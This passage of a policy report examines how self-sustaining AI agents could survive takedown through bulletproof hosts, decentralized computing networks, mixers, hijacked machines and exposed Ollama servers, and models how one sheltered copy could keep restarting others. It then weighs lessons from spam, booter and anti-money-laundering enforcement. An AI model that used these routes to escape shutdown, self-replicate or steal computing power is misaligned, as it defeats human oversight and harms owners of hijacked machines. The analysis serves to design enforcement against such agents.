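Legal orders can fail against hosts that ignore them, computing networks with no central operator, wallets that no company controls, and hijacked or privately owned machines. An agent can use these gaps to hold money in plenty of ways, but they offer far fewer places to run a strong model. These gaps are probably too small to support large numbers of self-sustaining agents today, but a single copy that survives in one could keep restarting copies elsewhere.

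An out-of-reach provider is a host or payment route that ignores legal orders or has no operator who could obey one.

| Gap | What an agent could get | Main limit | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bulletproof" hosts | Small servers that stay up despite complaints | Probably thousands of servers, run by criminals | Data centers, network operators, exchanges |
| Decentralized computing networks | Servers and AI chips without an identity check | Few chips that a customer can actually rent | The owner of each machine |
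| Self-custody wallets, mixers and privacy coins | Storage and movement of money | Somebody still has to accept the money | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges, sellers |
| Hijacked or private machines | Free or informal computing power | Mostly weak machines, and owners may notice | The machine's owner |

### Hosts that sell protection from the police

Bulletproof hosts rent servers to criminals and promise to resist attempts to shut them down. In March, Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host whose domain the FBI seized in October 2026, began openly advertising a protection plan for customers worried about the police. It promised that if it received an official request, it would move the customer's server to "another shell company" and switch it back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

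A plan like this would nearly eliminate a self-sustaining agent's restart costs. The example agent, which fails if its account is closed every 10 days, would survive at a host that never closed its account, provided its total costs stayed below its $5 daily income. Stricter duties on ordinary hosts would therefore make a bulletproof host worth paying extra for.

But the agent would be trusting a criminal. Whoever controls the machine can usually copy the secret key to the agent's wallet and take its money, and the agent would be unlikely to get help from the police.

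Governments have responded mainly with sanctions:

- On February 11, 2025, the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that leased internet addresses to affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group, according to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025).
- On May 20, 2025, the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a host that Russia's intelligence agencies had often used for cyberattacks.
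- In July 2025, the US sanctioned Aeza Group, two affiliated companies and four of its leaders, as the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* announced.
- In November 2025, the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025) also names two of its key personnel.
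- On July 13, 2026, the US sanctioned First VPN Service, which hid customers' locations and rented them servers, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Cybercrime Enablers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

These measures often moved the business instead of ending it. Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* reports that after the July 2025 sanctions, Aeza shifted its internet addresses to Hypercore, a British company, and used firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The Record reports that the US and Britain had to sanction Hypercore separately that November.

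Stark had even more warning. News of the EU sanctions leaked nearly two weeks early, and in that time its network passed to a new Dutch company, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026). The security firm GreyNoise later saw the same malicious traffic coming from the new company without significant interruption, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026). Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men on May 18, 2026, almost a year after the sanctions.

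The Stark case also shows that these hosts depend on ordinary businesses. Stark's servers and some of Virtualine's were in Dutch data centers. First VPN's administrator used false names to buy infrastructure from companies that might otherwise have refused him, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. Requiring hosts to check their resellers could therefore reach some bulletproof hosts through their suppliers.

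Enforcement would do less against a host with its own data center in a country that protects it. Media Land controlled a company called Data Center Kirishi in Russia. American sanctions forbid Americans to deal with such a company, but they don't shut down its machines. Russia has tolerated hosts whose customers attack foreigners. It might be less tolerant of agents that answer to nobody, but no known case has tested this.

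The known bulletproof hosts are fairly small. In the Virtualine case, Dutch police seized dozens of physical servers that ran hundreds of virtual ones, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. The blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs estimated that Virtualine received nearly a fifth of the illicit money going to the bulletproof hosts it tracked in 2026, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026).

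These figures suggest an industry with thousands of servers rather than millions, though money is only a rough guide to capacity and Virtualine also had machines outside the Netherlands. Most of the industry's known customers need machines for phishing, malware and stolen data, which don't require AI chips. A small server can run an agent's own program, but the agent would have to get a strong model from somewhere else.

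### Decentralized computing networks

Akash and io.net let people rent computing power from many separate owners. On Akash, the customer describes the machine it wants, owners bid for the job, and the customer picks one. The customer puts crypto in an escrow account on a blockchain, and software pays the owner from that account as the job runs. The rental ends when the balance runs out. An agent could rent computing power this way from a crypto wallet without giving a name.

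Advertised capacity is a poor guide to what a customer can rent. Akash had a few dozen active suppliers and hundreds of AI chips in 2025. Io.net has claimed hundreds of thousands of chips, but in April 2024, when people were registering fake machines to collect rewards, a security update cut its count of connected chips from about 600,000 to about 10,000. Even real chips may be busy, or spread across home computers that are too slow to work together on a large model.

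If 500 suitable chips were available and each copy of a strong open-weight model needed eight, the network could run 62 copies. Each copy could answer requests from many agents, so the network could support more than 62 agents, but they would have to share the cost and compete with paying customers.

It is also easier to find someone to serve with an order than the word "decentralized" suggests. On Akash, each machine has an owner who can end the rental. Overclock Labs, which started Akash, can restrict the website it runs, although customers can still deal with the network directly. Io.net relies more on a company to match customers with machines, so one order might reach much of its business. Neither network appears to require an identity document from ordinary customers.

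A provider duty could apply to anyone who rents out a machine, including through such a network. An Akash supplier in Texas would have to verify its customer or require the customer to show a credential from a trusted issuer. Enforcing this against hundreds of small owners would be tedious, and foreign owners could ignore it. But larger data centers are easier to find, and they are more likely to have the chips a strong model needs.

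Confidential computing hides a running program's data even from the machine's owner, which could make the owner's cooperation less useful to enforcers. The machine's chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, so an agent could check that the machine will hide the agent's keys before moving them there. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between the agent framework ElizaOS and the Oasis blockchain that lets developers run agents on a network of such machines.

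A host who can't see the program running on their machine can truthfully deny knowing that it is a self-sustaining agent, so a law that punished only hosts who knowingly served agents would be easy to avoid. But the host could still ask a verified person to come forward, and turn off the machine if nobody did.

### Wallets, mixers and Van Loon v. Treasury

Software can create a new self-custody wallet in a fraction of a second, so there is practically no limit on how many an agent can have. An agent could also use a mixer or a privacy coin to hide where its money came from. A mixer pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily match them with later withdrawals. Privacy coins, such as Monero, hide details of every payment by design.

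Tornado Cash is a mixer made of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits a standard amount and keeps a secret code. Later, the user withdraws the same amount to a new wallet by proving they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. In 2020, its developers gave up their power to change or delete the core contracts. North Korean hackers laundered stolen money through it, and the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022.

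Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury Department over the sanctions, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law covers only "property," and the court reasoned that owning something includes being able to keep others from using it. No one could do that with the unchangeable contracts, so they were not property. Even after the sanctions, North Korean hackers could use them.

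The Treasury argued that the code also counted as a contract or a service, both of which its regulations treat as property. The court disagreed because it found no agreement between two parties and considered the code a tool that people use, not a service that someone performs. It acknowledged a gap in how the law covers new technology, but said Congress would have to fill it.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The next month, a district court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The people behind the software could still be prosecuted. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

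*Van Loon* protects much less than an entire AI agent. A language model is far too large to run inside an Ethereum contract, so the agent still needs a server that somebody owns. An ordinary wallet is also controlled by whoever holds its key.

Enforcement would be harder against an agent that kept its savings in an unchangeable contract programmed to pay any host that ran a copy of the agent. Under the court's reasoning, the Treasury might be unable to sanction the contract. But if the savings were in USDC, Circle would still be technically able to freeze them, because the ruling limited only the Treasury's authority. Authorities could also pursue a host that accepted the payments.

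A mixer would mainly help an agent that had stolen its money, or whose earlier wallet investigators had linked to other copies of the agent. An agent that earns its money writing product descriptions has less to hide. A mixer also wouldn't help an agent earn money or find a server, and a host that asked for the name of a responsible person would still want it, however clean or untraceable the money was.

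### Uneven adoption of crypto rules

FATF (2026) reports that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its question had passed a law to apply the travel rule, which makes exchanges pass on customers' details. That is 83%, up from 73% a year earlier. The figures are self-reported, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network didn't answer the survey.

Of the 91 jurisdictions that had passed travel rule laws, 55 (60%) had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action focused on the rule, although FATF describes this share as "almost half" in its summary. Only 36 jurisdictions reported acting on the rule, about one in six of the whole FATF network, though some of the network's other members ban crypto businesses outright.

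Outside assessments show less compliance than the survey does. As of April 2026, assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on FATF's crypto standard as a whole. One was fully compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant and 33 were not compliant.

The gap is smaller when measured by market share. The jurisdictions that FATF tracks most closely account for about 97% of the world's crypto market, and most of them have passed the travel rule, but Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam were among those that reported they hadn't. An agent needs only one exchange that will serve it, and FATF describes offshore exchanges that tell customers to evade local restrictions by hiding their location or giving false information.

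Decentralized finance, in which smart contracts do the work of an exchange or lender, is further out of reach. FATF's standards apply when someone controls the service, even if that person is hard to identify, but not when it is truly decentralized. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered, 132 had not identified any decentralized finance service in their territory that the standards would cover, and only two had licensed or registered one. An agent could use decentralized finance to swap its bitcoin for a stablecoin, but it would still need a host that accepted the stablecoin.

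### Hijacked and privately owned machines

There are many hijacked machines. In 2024, the US Justice Department announced the takedown of the 911 S5 botnet, which was linked to more than 19 million internet addresses. Most hijacked devices are home computers, routers or television boxes, which can't run a large model. But an agent could use them to disguise its location, store backups or run the small program that calls a model hosted elsewhere.

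An agent could steal model access separately. The security firm Sysdig reported in 2024 that attackers were using stolen cloud passwords to run models, which it estimated could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Some owners of machines that run models don't set a password. In January 2026, the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 machines running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models, that anyone on the internet could reach. Many run only small models, and they aren't always online, but an agent that found a suitable one could send it requests without paying.

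Agents that run on hijacked computers are the hardest gap for a provider duty to close, because customer checks don't catch intruders. The threat depends on how long an agent can run before the owner notices a large bill, a slow computer or unfamiliar software. An agent that uses a little computing power on each of many machines may last much longer than one that takes over an expensive server.

Somebody could run an open-weight model on a gaming computer at home without dealing with a hosting company. If that person supplies the computer and pays for electricity, the agent still depends on a human sponsor and isn't self-sustaining. If the agent pays the person rent, the person becomes a very small host. Legislators could require such hosts to check their customers, but regulators would struggle to find them.

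### Pressure on the suppliers of out-of-reach providers

A provider beyond the reach of enforcement usually needs other businesses to connect its servers to the internet, sell it machines and convert at least some of its income into ordinary money.

Network operators have perhaps the most immediate power. Each large network on the internet has a number that other networks use to send traffic to it. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their numbers in about a year. Losing a number can cut off every server at a host without anyone entering the building. But the host may return under a new name, and Virtualine wrote in an open letter after the seizure that rebranding might take a day or less.

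The EU's experience with Stark suggests that authorities should target all of a host's connections at once. Stark had two main links to the wider internet. The EU sanctioned the company that provided one but missed MIRhosting, the Dutch firm that provided the other. MIRhosting then provided the renamed network's only connection.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins even when the wallet's owner and the host won't cooperate. FATF (2026) says that most identified illicit activity on blockchains now involves stablecoins, so this power covers much of the money that criminals use there.

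After an issuer froze more than $29 million linked to Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, Huione launched its own dollar-linked stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. Such a token is useful only if people accept it. In October 2025, FinCEN finalized a rule cutting off Huione from the US financial system, and in 2026 it proposed extending the rule to H-Pay Service and any other successor, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*.

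Exchanges are another enforcement point because they can refuse a host that tries to sell its crypto, even if they never deal with the agent it served. Virtualine promised customers that paying to its bitcoin addresses wouldn't expose them to money-laundering checks, but it then had to launder the proceeds. A host could avoid exchanges by paying its own suppliers in crypto, but few electricity companies or chip sellers accept it.

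Restricting chip supply works more slowly. The US export rule of November 2026 already makes sellers ask who will use certain foreign data centers. A government could go further and block large chip orders from hosts that don't identify their customers. This would make it harder for a bulletproof host to build a cluster for the strongest open-weight models, but it wouldn't affect chips already in use or ordinary computers that can run smaller models.

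### How one sheltered copy can restart the others

The earlier copying model treated every copy as equally exposed to takedown. Suppose instead that one copy runs on an out-of-reach provider and starts *s* new copies a day at law-abiding hosts. Each of those starts *r* more copies a day and faces takedown at a rate of *d* a day. If there are *n* exposed copies on average, their number stops changing when new copies balance takedowns:

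**s + r × n = d × n**

So, provided *d* is greater than *r*,

**n = s/(d − r)**

If every copy, sheltered or exposed, starts a new one every 10 days, *s* and *r* are both 0.1. The number of exposed copies then depends on how quickly hosts shut them down.

| Average time before takedown | Average number of exposed copies |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.25 |
| 5 days | 1 |
| 8 days | 4 |
| 9 days | 9 |
| 10 days or more | Grows without a fixed limit |

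In each of the first four cases, the replacement ratio is below 1, so the line would eventually die out if there were no sheltered copy. Because that copy survives, fast takedowns keep the number of copies small but never end the line. Closing accounts in two days instead of nine would still be a large improvement, reducing the average number of exposed copies from nine to 0.25.

The table assumes that someone can pay for all these restarts. In the earlier example, each new copy costs $40 and saves $2 a day. If an exposed copy survives for 10 days and sends back its $20, the sheltered copy that paid for it loses $20. A sheltered copy with its own surplus of $2 a day could afford that loss once every 10 days, which would support an average of one exposed copy. If a stablecoin issuer froze each exposed copy's savings before the copy sent them, the sheltered copy would lose the full $40 and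 could afford a restart only every 20 days, so the average would fall to half a copy.

A line of sheltered copies could continue even if each copy can be shut down. If the copies last 300 days on average, the line has a chance of lasting indefinitely as long as each starts more than one replacement in another shelter during that time. A backup needs even less, because it could sit on a hijacked machine as a stored file, using no model and spending no money, until a person or a small program restarted it.

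### Whether the gaps defeat the policy

The pessimistic view is that an agent needs only one willing host, so closing most accounts selects for agents that can find one. Qu and colleagues add that even a few agents could matter a great deal, citing early malware, botnets and blockchains, which looked marginal at first. The comparison with botnets fits an agent that attacks computers or steals money, but it is weaker for one that writes product descriptions, since a single surviving copy would do little harm.

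The optimistic view is that the gaps are too small or too expensive to matter. This is most convincing for the strongest models, because developers control access to the ones they don't release, and the largest open-weight models need machines that few providers beyond the reach of enforcement seem to have. Agents could steal access, but they would have to keep finding new victims. The argument is less convincing for small models, which run on ordinary computers, and it will weaken further if these models become good enough to earn what it takes to pay for their own operation.

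Neither view accounts for which agents would move. An agent built to survive could find a bulletproof host or a decentralized network in advance. An abandoned agent designed to run an online shop might simply stop when its host closed the account. Provider duties would therefore probably work better against neglected agents than against those whose creators expected a shutdown.

Enforcement through hosts could also make the surviving agents harder to deal with, by pushing them to less cooperative hosts. A law-abiding host can pass on complaints, keep records and turn off a machine when an agent starts causing harm. Virtualine, by contrast, kept a criminal forum online after repeated warnings from police in three countries. A legislature could reduce the number of agents that move by letting hosts keep serving any agent for which a verified person accepts responsibility. Only agents without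 such a person would then have a reason to leave.

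## What happened when hosts and payment firms had to enforce other laws?

Enforcement through payment firms nearly ended online card sales of counterfeit software in 2011 and 2012. Few banks would serve the sellers, and a test purchase could identify each seller's account. Police seizures of websites that sell cyberattacks had less effect, reducing attacks for about six weeks at most. Money laundering controls recover a tiny share of criminal proceeds and have caused some lawful customers to lose their accounts. AI agents have some of the same weak points as the software sellers but would be much harder to identify.

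### Three banks behind most spam sales

Selling pills through spam depends on a chain of suppliers who register the domain, host the shop, process the card payment and ship the goods. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed this chain from nearly a billion web addresses that appeared in spam between August and October 2010. They also ordered pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and software from the advertised shops, and traced the payment to the seller's bank in 76 cases.

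Only 13 banks handled those 76 purchases. When the researchers weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks accounted for more than 95% of the goods.

Spammers' other suppliers were concentrated too. One Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the domains, and one Romanian company hosted more than 10% of the web servers. But a spammer who lost either could easily replace it, since a new domain cost as little as a dollar and thousands of companies rented out servers. Replacing a bank was harder, because a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study, and although many sellers changed banks, only one new bank appeared.

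Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the banks serving spammers. They had shown that the spam business was vulnerable at the payment stage, but they hadn't tested what would happen if someone blocked the payments.

### What sellers did when their accounts closed

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners gained a faster way to complain. A software company could buy a pirated copy of its own product and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act. A bank that ignored complaints risked fines and, eventually, losing the right to serve merchants. Banks were bound by their contracts with the card networks, though the White House had helped negotiate the complaint process.

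In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by placing 676 orders with 40 sales programs over two years, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a seller whose account was no longer in use.

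| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly led sellers to move to other banks. Overall, the share that stopped taking payments was almost the same with or without a complaint, but the results differed by product. For software, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints (38%) were followed by no further successful purchase, compared with 8 of the 44 without (18%). For pharmaceuticals, the figures were 4 of 32 (13%) and 26 of 141 (18%), so there is no sign that complaints stopped pharmacies from taking payments. These numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused an order because they suspected an investigator.

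McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one large manufacturer filed complaints against every seller and then against each new account the seller opened. Banks had little reason to accept a customer who was certain to draw another complaint. An underground forum user wrote that all the counterfeit-software programs had closed. A Latvian bank that several sellers used also collapsed at about the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause.

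Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products. Other manufacturers could have complained about the remaining products but hadn't organized to do so. Pharmacies had more money and more ways to adapt. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generics, and many disguised their payments as sales of groceries or cosmetics. These miscoded payments rose from about 10% of pharmaceutical transactions in 2010 to nearly 70% by 2012.

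Some pharmacies also started checking their customers' identities to keep investigators out. One marketer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through after his program demanded photo ID. A small host that has to ask every customer for ID could also lose orders, although people buying pills from a spammer have unusual reasons to avoid showing a license.

Banks also often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and the merchant could lose that money if the account closed. Holdbacks could be useful against agents too. The agent in the earlier example earns $5 a day, saves $2 of it and needs $40 to restart. If a marketplace held back 10% of the agent's income, the agent would have $45 when its account closed after 30 days, just enough to restart. With a 20% holdback, it would have only $30. Honest sellers would still get all their money, but later.

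### PayPal against DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

In 2014, most booters took payment through PayPal. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers monitored 23 of them for about six weeks and then began reporting their accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to three. The share of time in which booters couldn't take PayPal rose from 20% to 63%, and seven of the 23 shut down.

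PayPal's closure of booters' accounts is the closest measured example of lowering *T*, the first section's term for the number of days before a provider closes an account. It worked partly because PayPal also froze the money in the accounts. In a message on its front page, one defunct booter blamed PayPal for forcing its owners to pay for servers with their own money.

Most of the surviving booters added bitcoin or other payment methods. *Stress Testing the Booters* argues that these brought in fewer customers than PayPal, since booters kept opening PayPal accounts even though they lost money in them. That argument was convincing in 2014, when few teenagers owned bitcoin, but it is weaker for an agent whose customers already pay in stablecoins. The researchers also had to keep finding and reporting new accounts, and the study didn't measure whether the number of attacks fell.

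### How quickly seized websites returned

Police have mostly targeted the websites of booters (DDoS-for-hire services) rather than their money. In December 2018, the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one of them had registered a spare domain six months earlier. A login from the old site still worked on the new one, which ranked among the world's million most visited sites within three days of the seizure.

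A larger campaign began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured its effects using four attack datasets and records of attempts to visit the seized sites. Some of the researchers had also helped police choose the targets.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48, about half of those operating | 11, nine of them for the second time |
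| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

Even the six-week fall in attacks may overstate what police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Two large booters survived both waves, and together they accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported. New, smaller services replaced much of the lost supply.

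Booter sellers also learned from the first wave of seizures. Among the nine booters that police seized twice, the median time from registering a new domain to getting back online was one hour. The share of seized domains registered in the US fell from 88% to 69%, which made the next seizure harder for American police. Hosts and payment firms should expect agents, or the people who write their software, to prepare in the same way.

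Booters that came back after the seizures drew 80–90% less traffic to their new sites than to their old ones, even though many of the sites looked almost identical. An agent that depends on regular customers could have the same problem. If it had been earning $5 a day and lost 80% of that after returning under a new name, it would earn $1 a day and couldn't pay its $3 daily running cost. An agent that trades crypto has no customers to lose, and an agent that sells to customers could keep them by giving them a wallet address and a way to contact the agent that no single host controls.

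*Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the study, concludes that police probably can't eliminate booters but can keep pushing them back, ideally until only committed criminals use them. Police seized another 53 domains in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Repeated temporary disruption is a reasonable goal for a nuisance but would be a poor one for an agent that caused serious harm within its first six weeks.

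*How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), an online experiment on illicit trade, offers some evidence that enforcement can be useful without shutting a market down. It compares attacks on sellers' ratings with attacks on delivery, and finds that blocking only some deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. Participants in an experiment can't move to another country or find another supplier, though, so the effect could fade faster in a real market.

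### How much criminal money do bank checks recover?

Money laundering rules are the largest test of a legal duty on payment firms, and they do very badly when measured by the share of criminal money that authorities seize. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.

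In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol calculated that anti-money laundering rules reduced criminals' finances by less than 0.1%, and that complying with them cost more than a hundred times the amount recovered. These figures depend on guesses about how much criminals earn, which nobody can observe directly, but the guesses would have to be very wrong before recoveries looked large beside the costs.

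Defenders of the rules reply that recovered money is the wrong measure because it leaves out deterrence. Recovery figures don't include frauds abandoned because no bank would take the money, or the fees that drug traffickers pay to launderers. This is a fair objection to treating recovery as the whole benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large. Nobody can count the crimes the rules deterred, and one could defend almost any expensive rule the same way.

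The dispute looks different for AI agents because deterrence works partly through fear and partly through cost. A self-sustaining agent can't be sent to prison, but it has to pay its bills. If identity checks forced the example agent to pay a front 20% of its income, it couldn't afford to restart when its account closed after 30 days. The rule would have worked even though the authorities recovered nothing.

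An agent with a large income could pay the same 20% and keep operating, just as a profitable drug business can afford a launderer. Recovery rates are therefore little evidence of whether checks would stop poor agents. The survival of large criminal businesses, however, is a good reason to doubt that checks would stop rich ones.

Rules can also fail because firms don't follow them. TD Bank, one of the largest banks in North America, pleaded guilty in October 2024 after its American business failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, over six years. If a heavily supervised bank could do this, regulators would struggle to ensure that thousands of small hosts did their checks properly.

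### Operation Choke Point and the customers banks dropped

In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The idea, much like the one in *Click Trajectories*, was that cutting a fraudster off from the banks might be quicker than proving each fraud. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. In 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by merchants using its accounts.

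Banks also had reason to drop lawful businesses. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, published a list of merchant types associated with high-risk payments, which put gun shops, coin dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Some bank executives took the list as a sign that the FDIC didn't want them to serve those merchants, especially payday lenders. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and its inspector general reported in 2015 that he had found no evidence that the agency used it to target banks. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that Choke Point had ended.

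Nobody has a reliable count of the lawful customers who lost accounts because of it. Much of the public evidence comes from payday lenders and gun sellers who complained to Congress or sued. Banks rarely explain why they close an account, so either a customer who blames the government or a bank that denies its involvement could be wrong.

In *Defunding Controversial Industries*, Kunal Sachdeva, André Silva and colleagues studied business lending, which is easier to measure than account closures. They found that the banks under pressure cut lending to companies in the affected industries, but most of those companies borrowed from other banks on similar terms. This is reassuring for honest companies, but it also suggests that pressuring some suppliers to cut off an AI agent may only redirect it to others.

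Money laundering rules have had a similar effect on a larger scale. Based on a survey, the US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money laundering risks. Some of the account holders may well have been criminals, but it's impossible to tell from the survey how many.

Banks behave this way because a bad customer can cost them a large fine, while a good customer brings in only a small profit. A cloud host under a provider duty would face the same choice. In the earlier example of a detection test, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged customers was really an agent. If each customer brings in $12 of profit a year, and the host pays a fine for every agent it keeps, then

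**break-even fine = $12 × (100,094 flagged accounts / 95 agents) ≈ $12,600**

With any larger fine, the host would save money by closing all 100,094 accounts without reviewing them. A legislature could avoid this by penalizing hosts for failing to ask customers to name a responsible person, rather than for having an agent as a customer.

Loosely defined duties are now harder to defend in American politics. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking" that told regulators to stop pressuring banks over reputational risk. A statute requiring a responsible person for every server would be easier to defend than informal advice to avoid customers who look like AI agents.

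### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

The counterfeit-software campaign had three advantages that the booter seizures mostly lacked. Few banks would accept the sellers as customers, replacing a bank was slow and expensive, and a test purchase gave clear evidence against a particular account. Money laundering controls lack such clear evidence, because a criminal's transfer often looks like anyone else's. An AI agent's suppliers differ in how many alternatives to them exist, how slow and expensive they are to replace, and how clearly a violation can be tied to an account.

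| Supplier | How many alternatives? | How costly is a replacement? | What would identify the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of one of the strongest models | Few | High, if the others also refuse | Patterns of use, which a reseller can hide |
| Stablecoin issuer | Few widely accepted ones | High if the issuer freezes the savings, otherwise low | A wallet that someone has already linked to the agent |
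| x402 facilitator | Few | Low, because sellers can process their own payments | Repeated payments for servers and model calls |
| Cloud host | Thousands | Low for a small server | Very little |

The strongest models have few suppliers, so they come closest to the banks in the spam studies. Small servers are more like spammers' domains, because an agent that loses one can buy another the same day. Servers could become harder to replace if most hosts refused agents and only specialists served them. Advertising for criminal hosting is already concentrated. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026), a study of advertising on Telegram, finds that one community carried 50.3% of the messages it classified as selling infrastructure. But many sellers can advertise in one place, and the study doesn't measure who owns the servers or whether they withstand a takedown.

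A spammer who lost a merchant account could lose weeks of sales and, in some cases, more than $1 million in withheld revenue. An agent that loses a $5 server loses very little unless the host or a payment firm also takes its savings. Checking identities, withholding revenue and freezing funds could make a lost server or account harder or more expensive to replace, and each measure would be more effective if several providers used it. An agent can also prepare for such losses more thoroughly than most people do, for example by keeping accounts and backups at five hosts.

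Agents differ most from counterfeiters in that buying from them doesn't prove the offence. A software company that buys a pirated copy of its own product has its proof, but a product description bought from an agent could equally have come from a freelancer or from an agent with an attentive owner.

Test purchases could still work if investigators used them to test hosts rather than agents. They could have their own agent, with a funded wallet but no responsible person, try to rent a server. A host that accepted it would have broken the rule, and nobody would need to work out which existing customers were agents. Testing 1,000 hosts would cost about $5,000 in server fees. It would catch careless hosts, but not careful ones deceived by a front.

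In the software campaign, the manufacturer also had a strong reason to persist. It was losing sales, so it paid investigators to track down each new account. No company has a similar reason to pursue an agent that pays its bills and does honest work. A regulator would have to track down the agent's accounts instead, probably with less money and less interest in any single case.

### An opponent that doesn't fear prosecution

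Some of the booters that never returned after December 2022 closed because their operators were afraid. Vu and colleagues quote one operator who called his illegal income risky and expected more police action. All the services that police seized in May 2023 reopened, perhaps because the nervous operators had already left. An AI agent would resemble the remaining operators from the start, so the 48% of services that quit after the first wave probably overstates how well enforcement would work against agents.

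Legal warnings can still deter the people around an agent. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues linked the campaign to a halt in the growth of attacks on British targets, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect faded soon after the advertisements stopped.

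A similar campaign could target people who search for ways to earn money by renting out their identities. It would need a law that made fronting for an agent an offence, and it would work only on people who thought they might get caught. If an agent had to pay those people more, it would have less money left for its next restart.

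## Would duties on providers work better than rules on models?

Provider duties would probably work better than model rules against an agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented server, because no developer can switch that model off. Model rules would do more to prevent the theft of frontier models and limit what agents can hack. As of December 2026, the model rules in force mostly require testing and reporting for catastrophic risks, and an agent that quietly pays its own bills would trigger few of them.

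### Model rules already on the books

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and open-weight models above that threshold are not exempt. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the act another way. Meta, which had released some of the most widely used open-weight models, declined to sign.

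Signatories to the code must pay particular attention to four risks, including loss of control, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication as a possible cause. A signatory therefore has to consider whether its model could copy itself. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on such risks before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. It then has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026.

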